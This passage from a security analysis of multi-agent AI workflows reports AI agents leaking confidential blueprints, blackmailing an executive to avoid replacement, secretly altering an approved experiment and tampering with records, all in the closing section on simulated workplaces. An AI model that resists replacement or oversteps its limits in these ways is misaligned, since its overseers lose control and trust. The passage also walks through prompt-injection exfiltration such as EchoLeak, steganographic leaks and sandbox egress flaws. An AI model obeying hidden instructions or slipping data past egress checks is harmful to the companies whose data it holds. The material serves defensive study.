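MASLEAK and CIA put the attacker in a customer's position. A company inside the workflow can see more, because it receives genuine messages from other companies' agents. *WebWeaver* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls one ordinary agent in a larger team. Its example is a research project in which several universities each run an agent, and one university wants to learn how the whole system is structured. Of these experiments, *WebWeaver* comes closest to the curious company that the Strasbourg classes leave out.

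The attacker starts with a list of the participating agents and a collection of messages labelled by sender, gathered from its own separate system. It uses these to train a program that recognises each agent by its writing, which identifies the agents that write directly to the attacker's agent. The program scored 0.88 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect, so removing the senders' names from messages would hide very little. A second program, trained on the structures of known teams, infers the remaining connections between agents.

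This passive version scored between 0.79 and 0.82 for the links it recovered. In an active version, the attacker's agent gets its neighbours to forward their past conversations and pass the request on to their own neighbours. The active version scored between 0.87 and 1.0.

Only the passive version fits the description "honest but curious". A company that ran the active version would be breaking the agreed procedure, which would make its agent malicious. The studio could try to block the active version by limiting which requests agents may make of one another, but this would not stop the passive version, which only reads messages that arrive anyway. However, Xiong and colleagues used small models, and a real partner may not have a labelled collection of the other agents' messages.

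Two recent defences try to make the visible evidence misleading. One, by He and colleagues, keeps the real connections between agents but rewrites the reasoning that outsiders can see so that it suggests a different structure. This would do little against a partner, because the messages between agents stay genuine. The other, *Illusion* (Cheung, Guo and colleagues, 2026), adds decoy messages between agents that would not normally communicate.

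With the decoys in place, CIA's score for recovering links fell from over 0.87 to 0.62, and the team kept its accuracy in 16 of 18 settings. Three decoy links added about 1,000 tokens. A curious partner would also see the decoys, but Cheung and colleagues tested them only against attackers who had obtained the team's messages from outside.

### Credentials and paid access

The original pair of assets leaves out credentials, although the Strasbourg system depends on them. Each workflow agent has a proxy, a small program that checks its traffic, and each proxy has a certificate and keys that prove its identity to the other proxies. The orchestrator stores the keys that unlock the agents' files. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that using a separate key for each agent does little to stop a skilled attacker who gets into the orchestrator's key store.

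AI agents often hold further credentials for outside services. Forough and colleagues name credential theft as one of the main threats to agents, but none of their nine security goals is specifically about credentials. The omission is easy to make because a stolen password often matters only for the data it protects, so credentials can seem like a route to data and business intelligence rather than a separate asset.

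Paid model access is a counterexample. Suppose somebody steals the key the colour company's agent uses to call a commercial language model. The thief can run their own jobs from their own computer while the colour company pays the bill. No film or method has leaked, and the studio's controls detect nothing because the traffic never passes through the workflow. Similarly, someone who steals a key to a payment system wants to move money and may not care about the company's files.

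Stolen access can also help an attacker get the other assets. Copying a model from its answers can take a very large number of answers, and an attacker with a stolen key can have them billed to someone else. An attacker can also gain access by stealing another asset. If a developer writes a key into a system prompt, anyone who extracts the prompt gets the key.

Credentials need different protection from the other assets because their owner can replace them. The studio can't recall a leaked film, and a contractor can't take back a method that a competitor has learned, but either can cancel a stolen key within minutes of discovering the theft. It therefore makes sense to make each key expire soon and to limit how much it can spend. The Strasbourg system already renews its proxies' certificates periodically.

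### Which attacker can reach which asset

The table shows what each position offers an attacker who hasn't yet broken into anything or hijacked an agent. "Direct" means the attacker can read or use the asset itself. "Inference" means they may be able to work out at least part of it from answers, messages or side channels, such as the timing of a cache shared by several customers of a model server. The curious company's column covers only what belongs to the other companies.

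| Asset | External attacker | Co-located attacker | Malicious agent | Curious company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's data | None | Inference, from side channels | Direct, for whatever its task requires | Direct, for whatever its task requires |
| System prompts, tools and skills | Inference, if the agents answer outsiders | Inference, from side channels, or from answers if the agents answer outsiders | Direct for its own; inference for other agents' | Inference |
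| Wiring | Inference, if the agents answer outsiders | Inference, if the agents answer outsiders | Direct for its own links; inference for the rest | Direct for links to its own agents; inference for the rest |
| Fine-tuned weights | Inference (an imitation), if the model answers outsiders | Inference (an imitation), if the model answers outsiders | Inference, or direct if it can open the files | Inference (an imitation) |
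| Credentials | None | Inference, from side channels | Direct, for those it holds | None |

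## The external attacker

An external attacker has no role in the workflow and no machine on the infrastructure that runs it, so an attack has to begin where the system accepts something from outside. In a system run by AI agents, the four main entry points are its public interfaces, its network traffic, the content its agents read and third-party software. The Strasbourg design puts a proxy in front of every workflow agent, and the proxies defend some of these entry points much better than others.

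| Point of contact | Example in the film chain | What the proxies check |
|---|---|---|
| Public interfaces | A stranger sends requests to the colour company's service | Whether the caller has a valid certificate and permission |
| Network traffic | A stranger intercepts footage on its way to the sound company | The identity of both ends; encryption hides the footage |
| Content the agents read | A stranger hides an instruction in the description of a reference photo | Who forwarded the photo, but not what the description contains |
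| Supplied software | A stranger adds hostile code to a plug-in that the effects company installs | Where the plug-in sends data, but not what else it does |

### A proxy in front of every service

Miller and colleagues conclude that an external attacker "cannot perform any data breach" against their system. They argue that nobody can reach a workflow agent except through its proxy, which requires a certificate that only the workflow's own services hold. The proxy then queries a second program, the policy engine, which decides whether the caller may perform the requested operation on the resource. The decision can also depend on circumstances such as the date, so a contractor's permission to send files can expire at a deadline.

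To test this, Miller and colleagues tried all 84 possible requests and recorded the traffic on two network interfaces at each of the seven services, for a total of 1,176 recordings. They checked that the proxies encrypted whatever left a service, let the permitted requests through and refused the rest. This shows that the system follows its policy, but not what would happen if an attacker stole a certificate or found a flaw in the proxy software. They also say that the protection depends on their trust assumptions and on a correct policy. Under those conditions, the claim seems reasonable for conventional software.

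The proxy's protection against external attackers is weaker for AI agents because the policy engine decides by caller, operation, resource and circumstances, without considering what a file says. Suppose a stranger hides an instruction in a photo's description, and the studio downloads the photo as a reference for the effects company. The studio is allowed to send files to the effects company, so the proxy forwards the photo, and the effects company's AI agent might follow the instruction even though the stranger never contacted the proxy.

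The design is much better at stopping data from leaving. A hijacked effects agent can send data only to the few destinations on its list, and the stranger isn't one of them. But AI agents often need to reach more destinations than the film services did, such as a search engine or a model provider, and any of these might pass the data on to someone else.

### What a remote attacker needs

Prompt injection lets a remote attacker use an agent's access without having any of their own. *Whispers in the Machine* (Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who can change the data inside just one of an agent's tools, for example by sending an email to an inbox the agent reads. The attacker can't alter the model or its system prompt. The attack works if the agent fetches a secret from another tool and releases it somewhere the attacker can see. An email tool can both bring in the attacker's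 instructions and send out the secret.

In one experiment, the researchers connected two Llama 3.1 models to Google's mail and file storage, and put a password in one of the stored files. A hostile email got the agent to find the password and send it to the attacker in 99% of 200 attempts. Both models are now very old, so the rate is weak evidence about current agents. An attack on current agents has the same requirements, though, and a defender can try to remove any one of them.

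### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers an employee's questions using their emails and the company files they can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could extract data from it by sending one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker who controlled only the text of an email. The attacker had no account at the company and could not ask Copilot anything. Copilot could read whatever the employee using it could. When the employee later asked an ordinary question, Copilot's search could retrieve the hostile email alongside genuine documents, and Copilot would follow the instructions in the email.

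Several boundaries then failed in turn:

- **Into the context.** A program that looks for injected instructions passed the email, which read like a normal business request to a person.
- **Inside the context.** Copilot handled the outsider's text together with internal documents, with no firm division between them.
- **Out of the model.** A filter was supposed to remove outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one way of writing them.
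- **Out of the company.** The chat window loaded images only from approved addresses. One approved Microsoft service would fetch other addresses on request, so it relayed the data to the attacker.

Copilot put confidential data in the address of an image in its answer. The chat window, not Copilot, sent out that data by requesting the image when it displayed the answer. A proxy around Copilot alone would have handled only a reply to an authorised employee. To stop this kind of leak, the controls have to cover whatever displays an agent's output, and approved destinations must not forward data to unapproved ones.

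Security specialists call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open a link. The employee did have to use Copilot, but people who have an assistant normally use it eventually. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and disclosed it in June. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

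Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first real-world exploit of its kind. The flaw was in a real product, but nobody is known to have used it against a customer. The vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists exploitation as "none". *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a close predecessor, a Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which an email made the assistant collect data from the inbox and put it into a link. The employee had to click that link for the data to leave, so EchoLeak's main advance was that it needed no click.

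A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the agent itself visited the attacker's address with the stolen data attached. The request came from the service's servers, so an employer monitoring its own computers and network might have seen nothing. The flaw was fixed in early August 2025.

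### How often hidden instructions work

In May 2026, Chen, Liu and colleagues ran much larger tests, described in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*. They built simulated copies of more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal, and checked whether each attack had achieved its goal, such as making an unauthorised payment. Their workflow tests cover office tasks like arranging meetings, collecting survey answers and paying invoices.

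The researchers first gave the agents malicious goals in plain words. In the workflow tests, every agent refused every time. The table shows the results when a third party hid instructions in the material or tools that an agent used for a legitimate task. The framework is the software that runs the agent's loop and connects the model to its tools.

| Framework | Model | Success of hidden attacks, workflow tasks | Success of hidden attacks, all 14 fields |
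|---|---|---|---|
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 65.9% | 55.7% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 63.1% | 46.7% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 50.8% | 40.0% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.0% | 41.7% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 42.4% | 17.7% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.8% | 25.2% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 26.1% | 35.6% |
| OpenClaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.3% | Not given |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.1% | Not given |
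| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | 7.2% | 28.5% |

The hidden attacks were also much better written than the plain requests, so the jump from 0% to 65.9% cannot be attributed to hiding alone. An automated attacker had refined each hidden attack over up to ten rounds. When Chen and colleagues put refined attacks directly into the user's request, many of those also worked, including 69.1% against GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's framework. The plain requests seem to have failed mostly because they had not been refined. A company that tests its agent only with obvious requests will therefore learn very little about its exposure to outsiders.

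The comparison between systems also needs care because the automated attacker practised on GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's framework, and the researchers then used its successful attacks on everything else. An attacker who practised on Claude Code would probably do better against it than these figures suggest. GPT-5.2 was much safer in OpenClaw than in OpenAI's framework. Chen and colleagues credit OpenClaw's design, but some of the difference could exist because the attacks were made for OpenAI's framework. GPT-5.2 also completed fewer ordinary workflow tasks in OpenClaw (61.0%) than in OpenAI's framework (76.4%).

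GPT-OSS-120B has the lowest rate on workflow tasks because it often failed before the attacker's instructions could take effect. It completed the user's legitimate task in only 43 of the 107 workflow attacks.

The totals cover many kinds of harm, and data theft was one of the harder ones to achieve in the workflow tests. It succeeded at most 46.7% of the time, whereas attacks that got the agent to send abusive or deceptive messages succeeded every time against GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's framework. The chance of success for an attacker who only wants the film is therefore lower than the totals, but still far higher than the studio should accept.

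Attackers often had more success with supplied software than with content. Across all their attack tests, Chen and colleagues found that instructions planted in content succeeded 22.2% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 26.7% against Gemini 3 Pro. Instructions planted in a skill succeeded 83.3% of the time against both. The skill percentages could come from a sample of just 18 attacks, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it makes sense that an agent would trust its own skills more than an incoming email.

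Software can also attack an agent without fooling the model. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, that Manifold Security published in July. The assistant waited for the user's click before starting certain tasks, but did not check that a person had made the click. Another browser extension could fake the click and make the assistant read the user's email, documents and calendar. Better resistance to prompt injection would not have helped, because the flaw was in ordinary code.

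### Newer models and repeated attempts

Models released since those tests do better. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's figures from August 2026. Direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time, while instructions hidden in emails, webpages, files and tool responses succeeded 3.77% of the time. Hidden instructions succeeded 3.32% of the time against GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% against GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI ran these tests in its own environments, so the difference between its figures and Chen and colleagues' is not a measure of progress. The results do show that hidden instructions can remain a problem after direct attacks have almost stopped working.

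Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Resistance to hidden instructions improved again in Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 The System Card*, a review of Anthropic's safety report.

A low rate for one attempt can still be a high rate for a patient attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

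P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for an older model, against which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, so attempts are evidently not independent, perhaps because no variation of an attack works on some tasks. Even so, 63% is a poor result for the defender when the attacker only has to send another ninety-nine emails.

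An attacker's success rate also depends on the setting, so a single rate for a model can hide large differences. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, an attacker broke through by the 200th attempt 57.1% of the time, even with extra safeguards.

### Separating instructions from data

Attackers exploit the mixing of instructions and data, so the obvious defence is to separate the two. Reddy and Gujral recommend marking text from outside the company as untrusted, but David C doubts that this will ever fully solve the problem.

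A company can instead prevent the assistant from reading any outside emails. Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of them after EchoLeak. This offers real protection, but the assistant then can't summarise a complaint that a customer has emailed.

*Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) cites CaMeL as a model for future work. CaMeL derives the agent's sequence of actions from the user's request alone, so text that the agent retrieves later can't change it. It also tracks where each piece of data may go. CaMeL completed most tasks on a standard benchmark, with some loss of usefulness. However, fixing the sequence of actions doesn't guarantee that the content is true. An agent can summarise a document correctly, send the summary to the right person and still pass on a lie from the document.

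### Limiting tools in a medical application

Kearns's own experiments show how far limiting an agent's tools can help a company. The application tested writes medical reports about hospital visits, some of which include a Covid-19 diagnosis. Originally, one agent had every tool, and the application built the agent's prompts from data held on the user's side. A logged-in user could alter that data before it reached the server, and attacks of this kind succeeded 59% of the time.

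The redesign assembles prompts on the server, which removes that route. It also divides the work among specialised agents, gives each a list of permitted tools, and screens incoming requests for suspicious text. Kearns ran 500 attack trials on five small models, using synthetic patient records.

| Attack | Success, original design | Success, redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the knowledge base | 31% | 10% |
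| Instructions in notes about the visit | 42% | 25% |
| Goals outside the report, such as disclosing data or misusing tools | 21.7% | 2.5% |
| Changing the diagnosis through the notes | 76.7% | 73.3% |

The last two rows regroup attacks from the first two by what the attacker wanted. Seven attacks disclosed patient records under the original design, and none did under the redesign. But of the 35 attacks that still worked, 32 changed the Covid-19 result. This is because the redesign can take away the access the agent needs to steal a record, but the agent only needs to write the report to give a false diagnosis. Kearns suggests copying results from the diagnostic software straight into the report, so that the language model cannot change them. Nobody has tested this in the application yet.

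In 43 trials, the redesign prevented an attack that had worked before. The screening program accounted for at most 6 of these and the lists of permitted tools for another 6. Kearns could not attribute the remaining 31 to any particular control. The evidence is also limited because Kearns ran each attack once per model, scored all the results alone, and decided to group them by goal after seeing them.

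Many of these attackers would also not be external, because they needed a login or the ability to write into the notes or the knowledge base. An outsider might get that access through a stolen account or another system that feeds the hospital's records, but the experiments measure only what happens once the text has arrived. The lesson about tools also applies to an outsider's text, since the agent reads the same words whoever wrote them.

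### What a signature can prove

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, make a much stronger claim than Kearns. They present a system in which the receiver rejects any operation that lacks cryptographic proof. They describe the resulting security as deterministic, unlike that of filters, which catch only some attacks, and write that "breaking the system requires breaking cryptography, not crafting clever prompts". Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security.

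The system resembles the Strasbourg proxies but makes finer checks. To use a tool, an agent signs the details of its request together with the identity of the governing policy. A checkpoint at the tool verifies the signature, confirms that nobody has substituted another policy, and applies the rules. When several policies apply, the checkpoint permits only what all of them permit. A rule can restrict the details of a request, such as an email's recipient, or require signed evidence of an earlier step, such as removing names from a file before exporting it.

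Rajagopalan and Rao give the example of a user who asks an agent to read some financial documents and email a summary to a colleague. An attacker could plant an instruction in one of the documents to send the summary to a stranger as well. If the agent obeys, it signs the request with its own key, so the signature is valid. Whether the email is sent then depends on the policy. A rule that allows only company addresses will block it, but a sales agent that has to write to customers may well have permission to email strangers.

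The paper's stated assumptions allow for this. Rajagopalan and Rao supply the mechanism and leave the policies to the customer, and they accept that a compromised application can still do whatever the policy permits. A missing policy adds no restrictions. In 174 test cases, the checkpoints caught every violation and raised no false alarms, which is good evidence that they work. But a checkpoint that applies its rules correctly will score perfectly even if those rules allow leaks, so the result can't show that a company has chosen rules that prevent them.

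The paper explicitly assumes that attackers can't forge signatures, that the central services holding keys and policies are trustworthy, and that the checkpoints run correctly. The last assumption is the most doubtful when an external attacker supplies software. By default, a checkpoint runs inside the same process as the application it polices, and the paper allows the attacker to control application code. Its defence relies on the attacker being unable to change the underlying framework. A poisoned framework update would change it, but the paper puts such attacks out of scope. The checkpoint at the receiving end would still limit the damage unless the attacker had reached it too.

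EchoLeak is a hard case for the design because the chat window made the final request. Loading an image to display an answer doesn't clearly belong to any of the paper's four boundaries (prompts, tools, data and context), unless somebody registers the chat window as a tool and writes a rule for it.

The claim of "deterministic security" holds for requests that an attacker has forged, altered or replayed, and for anything the policy forbids. The name is too broad, because the claim doesn't hold when a hijacked agent misuses a permission it really has. The narrower guarantee is still useful, since a company can inspect a written rule much more easily than it can predict a language model.

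### Is the sender of an email still external?

The EchoLeak attacker could make the company's assistant search internal files without having any access to the company, so "external" may not be the right word.

The external attacker is worth keeping as a separate category partly because the sender has no account to suspend, no contract to enforce and no machine in the deployment. The sender also receives neither the owner's data nor part of a task through the workflow, whereas a vendor who receives either is inside it. The company can refuse the sender's emails or limit what the agent does after reading them, but it can't manage the sender as it would an employee.

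The case against calling the sender external is that their words can influence which tools the agent uses, and the agent uses those tools with its own permissions. Many workflows also need text from outsiders. An insurer can't process a claim without the claimant's letter, so the claimant contributes to the work almost as regularly as a contractor does. Calling the claimant external could encourage the insurer to spend its money on keeping strangers out, even though it deliberately asks for their letters.

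The first argument seems to give the better definition. The second is mostly about the agent, which becomes malicious once it acts on the hostile text. If writing to an agent made somebody an insider, anyone with the address of a public inbox would be one, and the term would no longer separate people the company can discipline from people it can't. The colour company's employee who writes a note for the HDR company is inside the workflow because the workflow gave them the film and a job to do.

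The definition should therefore be based on authority. An external attacker has no authority in the workflow and no place in its deployment, but may have considerable influence over what the workflow's agents do. A system diagram should show that influence as an arrow from the public to every agent that reads text the public writes, even if no outsider can connect to the agent's machine.

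## The malicious agent inside the workflow

The studio sends the footage to the colour company's agent because the agent needs it to do its job. If the agent turns out to be malicious, it already has the footage without having to guess a password or break through a partition, and it only needs a way to send the footage to somebody outside the workflow.

When an AI agent writes and runs code, companies often confine that code to a sandbox, an environment isolated from their other systems. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* explains that a program with an open internet connection doesn't need to escape, because it can send anything it can read to an outside server. Vercel sells sandboxes with network controls, so it has an interest in this argument, but the reasoning is sound. The main defence against a malicious agent is therefore an egress policy, a set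 of rules for where the agent may send data.

### Four origins

An AI agent can start working against its owner for very different reasons.

| Origin | Example at the colour company | What the company has to fix afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Built or supplied to do harm | A plug-in copies the footage to the plug-in's maker | Its choice of supplier, and how it checks updates |
| Hijacked | The agent obeys an instruction hidden in a reference photo | What the agent reads, and what it may do after reading it |
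| Pursuing its goal by forbidden means | The agent posts a scene on a public site to get feedback on the colours | The goal, the limits on it, or the model |
| Faulty | The agent attaches the wrong file to a message | The setup or the software |

Docker Sandboxes, a tool for running AI coding agents, had a flaw that could let attackers steal developers' secret keys through third-party "kits" the developers had already approved. When a developer approved a kit, Docker recorded which internet domains the developer had authorised. According to SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026), Docker did not check the destinations again on later runs. An attacker who distributed a malicious update to an approved kit could therefore make Docker send the developer's key to the attacker's server. The flaw affected keys for 13 services, including OpenAI and GitHub, and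 the logs did not show that Docker had attached a key. Docker released a fix on November 30, 2026.

A hijacked agent works as intended until it follows an outsider's instructions, as Copilot did in EchoLeak. An agent can also do harm while pursuing the goal its owner gave it. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (2026) later recommended treating AI agents as insiders, with limited access and continuous monitoring.

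Faulty agents are probably much more common than malicious ones. Brömme lists hallucination, badly connected tools and poor human oversight among the causes of internal violations. Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, CI-Work, for one common kind of fault. It simulates office workflows in which an agent must pass on the essential content of internal material and withhold the sensitive parts. An agent could fail by writing a good project update that also mentions a colleague's medical leave.

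Sometimes the AI agent works as intended but the person using it is malicious. In June 2026, CyberScoop reported that the security company DTEX had tested Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work. In one test, the researchers had the assistant summarise information from Salesforce, a customer database, and paste it into a draft email. In another, it archived selected files and transferred them through its app. Each test required one simple request and 10 to 30 minutes of preparation. A dishonest employee could copy the same data by hand, but the agent saves time and may leave records that look like ordinary work.

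### Whether intent matters

A rule that blocks uploads to public sites applies to all four kinds of agent, so the proxy can refuse a request before anyone knows the agent's motive. Brömme points out that an agent's reports about itself can't show that they are complete, so the agent's own account of its motive would be weak evidence.

An agent's intent matters more once the policy blocks its direct request to send data out. A faulty agent will usually report an error or repeat the request, while one that is trying to leak the data may hide it in a message that the policy allows.

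### The Strasbourg defence step by step

Miller and colleagues designed their system assuming that any workflow agent may be malicious. Suppose one of the effects company's agents has finished a shot and is ready to send it to the colour company.

1. The orchestrator has already put the agent in its own container, inside a small group of containers called a pod. The pod also holds the agent's proxy and its policy engine.
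2. The shot is on an encrypted volume, a kind of virtual disk, that only this agent uses. If two agents shared a volume, one could leave files there for the other without going through the proxies.
3. The agent tries to send the shot, and the proxy intercepts the request, as it does all traffic to and from the agent.
4. The proxy checks the request with the policy engine, which refuses anything that no rule permits.
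5. If the engine agrees, the proxy contacts the colour company's proxy. Each checks the other's certificate, which is called mutual authentication, and they encrypt the shot on its way. The agent can't pose as another agent, and an impostor can't receive the file.
6. When the agent has finished all its tasks, the system destroys the pod so that nothing can leak from it later.

The studio controls both the program that gives the proxies their identities and the store that holds the policy. The policy engines fetch the policy from that store periodically, so if the studio withdraws a permission, an agent may still be able to use it until the next fetch.

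If a language model agent has saved a description of the scene in a memory service outside the pod, destroying the pod will not delete the description. The studio would have to delete that memory as well as the volume and its key.

Commercial sandboxes for AI agents now offer a simpler form of the same policy. A developer using Vercel's sandbox can list the domains that the code may contact, and the sandbox blocks all others. Cloudflare (2026) offers a similar list. Both let the developer change the rules while the sandbox is running. Vercel suggests allowing full internet access while the sandbox installs software, then restricting it before any untrusted code runs. However, some packages run code as they install, so it would be safer to keep confidential data out of the sandbox until the developer has restricted the connection.

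### Checking the policy and paying for it

The two types of request in the film chain are POST, which delivers data, and GET, which asks for it. With N services and M types of request, the number of possible requests is:

N(N − 1)M = 7 × 6 × 2 = 84

The eight requests that the policy permits are all POST requests. Six of them move the film from one company to the next. The other two let the first effects agent pass work to the other two effects agents, one of which sends to the colour company and the other to the sound company. Because the policy blocks every GET request, no agent can fetch data from another, so the film moves only when the agent that has it sends it on.

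There were 1,176 traffic recordings, 14 per request and two for each service. Ten of every 14 came from services not involved in the request, and the researchers checked that these recordings contained none of the request's traffic. The number of recordings grows roughly with the cube of the number of services. A chain of 14 services would need 10,192, so a company with hundreds of AI agents would probably have to test a sample.

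The recordings can't show whether somebody has written the wrong rules. In the 2021 journal version, Miller and colleagues add a way to find such mistakes. They convert the workflow specification and the deployed rules into the same kind of graph, then compare the two. A mismatch might reveal a permission that should apply only in working hours but applies all day. The comparison can't reveal a mistake in the specification itself.

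The policy engine makes the system somewhat slower. Across 910 starts with it and 910 without, it raised the average start-up time by about a third, from 5.93 to 7.87 seconds. Within one cloud region, the average request took 4.9 milliseconds without the engine and 13.6 milliseconds with the film policy and 1,000 extra rules, which made the policy almost 16 times as long. Between regions, where requests take longer anyway, policy size explained only 7% of the variation in request times, compared with 65% within a region.

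An extra 8.7 milliseconds is trivial next to the time a language model takes to write a reply. The two seconds at start-up could matter to a company that starts a new container for every short task, but the delay seems worth accepting to keep an unreleased film private.

### Whether the agent can still leak

Miller and colleagues conclude that a malicious agent "cannot leak data outside of the workflow" if their trust assumptions hold and the studio's policy is correct. They exclude physical leaks, such as an employee photographing a screen. Their tests support the claim for an agent that tries to send the film directly to a stranger. A more determined agent could try at least three other methods.

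A malicious agent could hide data in a message that the policy permits, because the policy engine doesn't examine file contents. A 4K frame has about 8.3 million pixels, each with three colour values. Changing those values too slightly for a viewer to notice could hide about 3 megabytes of data per frame. An effects agent could use this method to pass its employer's rendering code to an accomplice at the colour company.

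In the film chain, though, the accomplice can only send the code further along the chain. Hidden data leaves the workflow only when the studio releases the finished film, and compression for release would probably destroy much of it. The danger is greater if any agent in the chain has an outside connection.

A company can leave less room for hidden data by restricting what a message may contain. An agent that approves invoices might be allowed to answer only yes or no, so each answer carries one bit, not counting any information in its timing. A colour company has to send a whole film, so the studio's best option may be to re-encode the frames between companies. That would scramble many hidden messages but slightly reduce picture quality.

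A malicious agent could also get another agent to leak data. Mutual authentication proves who sent a note but not that the note is true. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes how agents accept one another's mistakes. If one agent picks out the wrong customer number, the next assumes it is right and retrieves the wrong account. A hostile agent could supply a wrong number on purpose. Forough and colleagues warn that one rogue agent can poison the reasoning of a whole group.

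Suppose the studio lets the sound company's agent upload clips to an outside review site. An effects agent with no outside access adds a note to its files saying that the studio wants the final scene posted there, and the sound agent posts it. Every step is on the list of permitted requests. Two of the three effects agents can get data to the sound agent, one directly and the other through the first, so both could use the new connection to send data outside.

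The sound agent's own policy still applies, so a false note can only make it misuse permissions it already has. In the original film chain, no agent has an outside connection, so a lie could spoil the work but not leak the film. A studio that adds a connection should work out which agents can send data to the agent that has it. The studio can also require its own confirmation for unusual uploads instead of accepting a note passed down the chain.

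Published guidance may not help companies much with this. Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security frameworks on their coverage of the risks of systems with several agents. Coverage of data leakage averaged 1.34 on a three-point scale, well below the 2 they considered the minimum. The scores are only a rough guide, since the researchers used generative AI to draft the list of threats and had an expert review it.

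The third possibility is a flaw in the filter. The Strasbourg proxy runs in the same pod as the agent it restricts, and Miller and colleagues treat the whole pod as one trust zone, with no encryption inside it. This fits badly with their assumption that the agent is malicious, because only the boundaries between the containers prevent the agent from tampering with the proxy. Vercel puts its firewall outside the virtual machine that contains the agent, which seems better because the agent would have to escape from the virtual machine before it could alter the firewall.

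Even a filter that the agent can't alter may have gaps. Vercel acknowledges in its documentation that a list of approved domains doesn't fully determine which application behind an approved address handles a request. Firerun's *Vercel Puts $1M on the Line to Prove Its Sandbox Holds* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Vercel offered hackers up to $50,000 for each flaw in its sandbox's isolation or firewall, from a $1 million pool. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that in October the security company AIR announced a flaw that could let an agent get data past Vercel's list of approved destinations.

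Contests like Vercel's can find flaws but can't prove that none are left, so it helps to give the agent less to leak. *Full Sandbox egress firewall now available on Hobby plan* (Tuttle, 2026) describes a firewall that adds secret keys to outgoing requests, so the agent can use a service without seeing the key. This works only if the firewall checks where each request is going. Docker also attached keys for the developer, and its flaw could send them to an attacker because it didn't recheck the destination. The method also doesn't protect the footage, because the colour company's agent has to see it.

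"Cannot leak" is therefore too strong a claim for most AI workflows, although the Strasbourg design leaves a malicious agent with far fewer options than an open internet connection would. The risk from the remaining gaps depends partly on how often agents look for them.

### How AI agents behave in simulated workplaces

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers. Each model played an email assistant at a fictional company and could send messages without approval. In one scenario, the company was a military contractor, and a competitor asked the assistant for confidential blueprints. The assistant's instructions were to serve American interests, but the company's new leadership was moving away from that goal. Every model leaked the documents, at rates ranging from 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 100% for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and two Gemini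 models.

The researchers also ran a version with no conflict over goals and no threat to replace the model. Only one model leaked anything, once in 100 attempts, which is good evidence that the conflict or the threat caused the behaviour. The rates are a poor guide to how often models would leak information in real companies, because the researchers had deliberately closed off the harmless options and revised the scenarios to make two Claude models misbehave more often. The models also had no proof that the competitor's email was genuine, so a scammer with no connection to the competitor might have obtained the same blueprints.

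Instructions did little to prevent leaks, which is the most useful result for a company choosing its defences. Claude Opus 4 leaked in 96% of attempts when it faced both a goal conflict and replacement. Instructions that included a ban on disclosing confidential information to outsiders reduced the rate only to 75%. An egress policy that blocked email to the competitor's address would have stopped all of those leaks, regardless of the model's reasoning about American interests.

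The 2025 models are now old, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's work on the problem since then. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the study's other main scenario, in which models blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues then searched for new failures in that summer's models, again in simulations.

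In one scenario, a research agent objects to an experiment that its team has approved. In another, the founder of a start-up that is closing down wants to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. In the third, an agent at an AI company finds evidence that the company is about to publish a misleading safety result. The table gives the number of runs, out of 20 for each model, in which the agent took the action described.

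| Model | Secretly altered the experiment | Tampered with the founder's records | Sent confidential information outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 17 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
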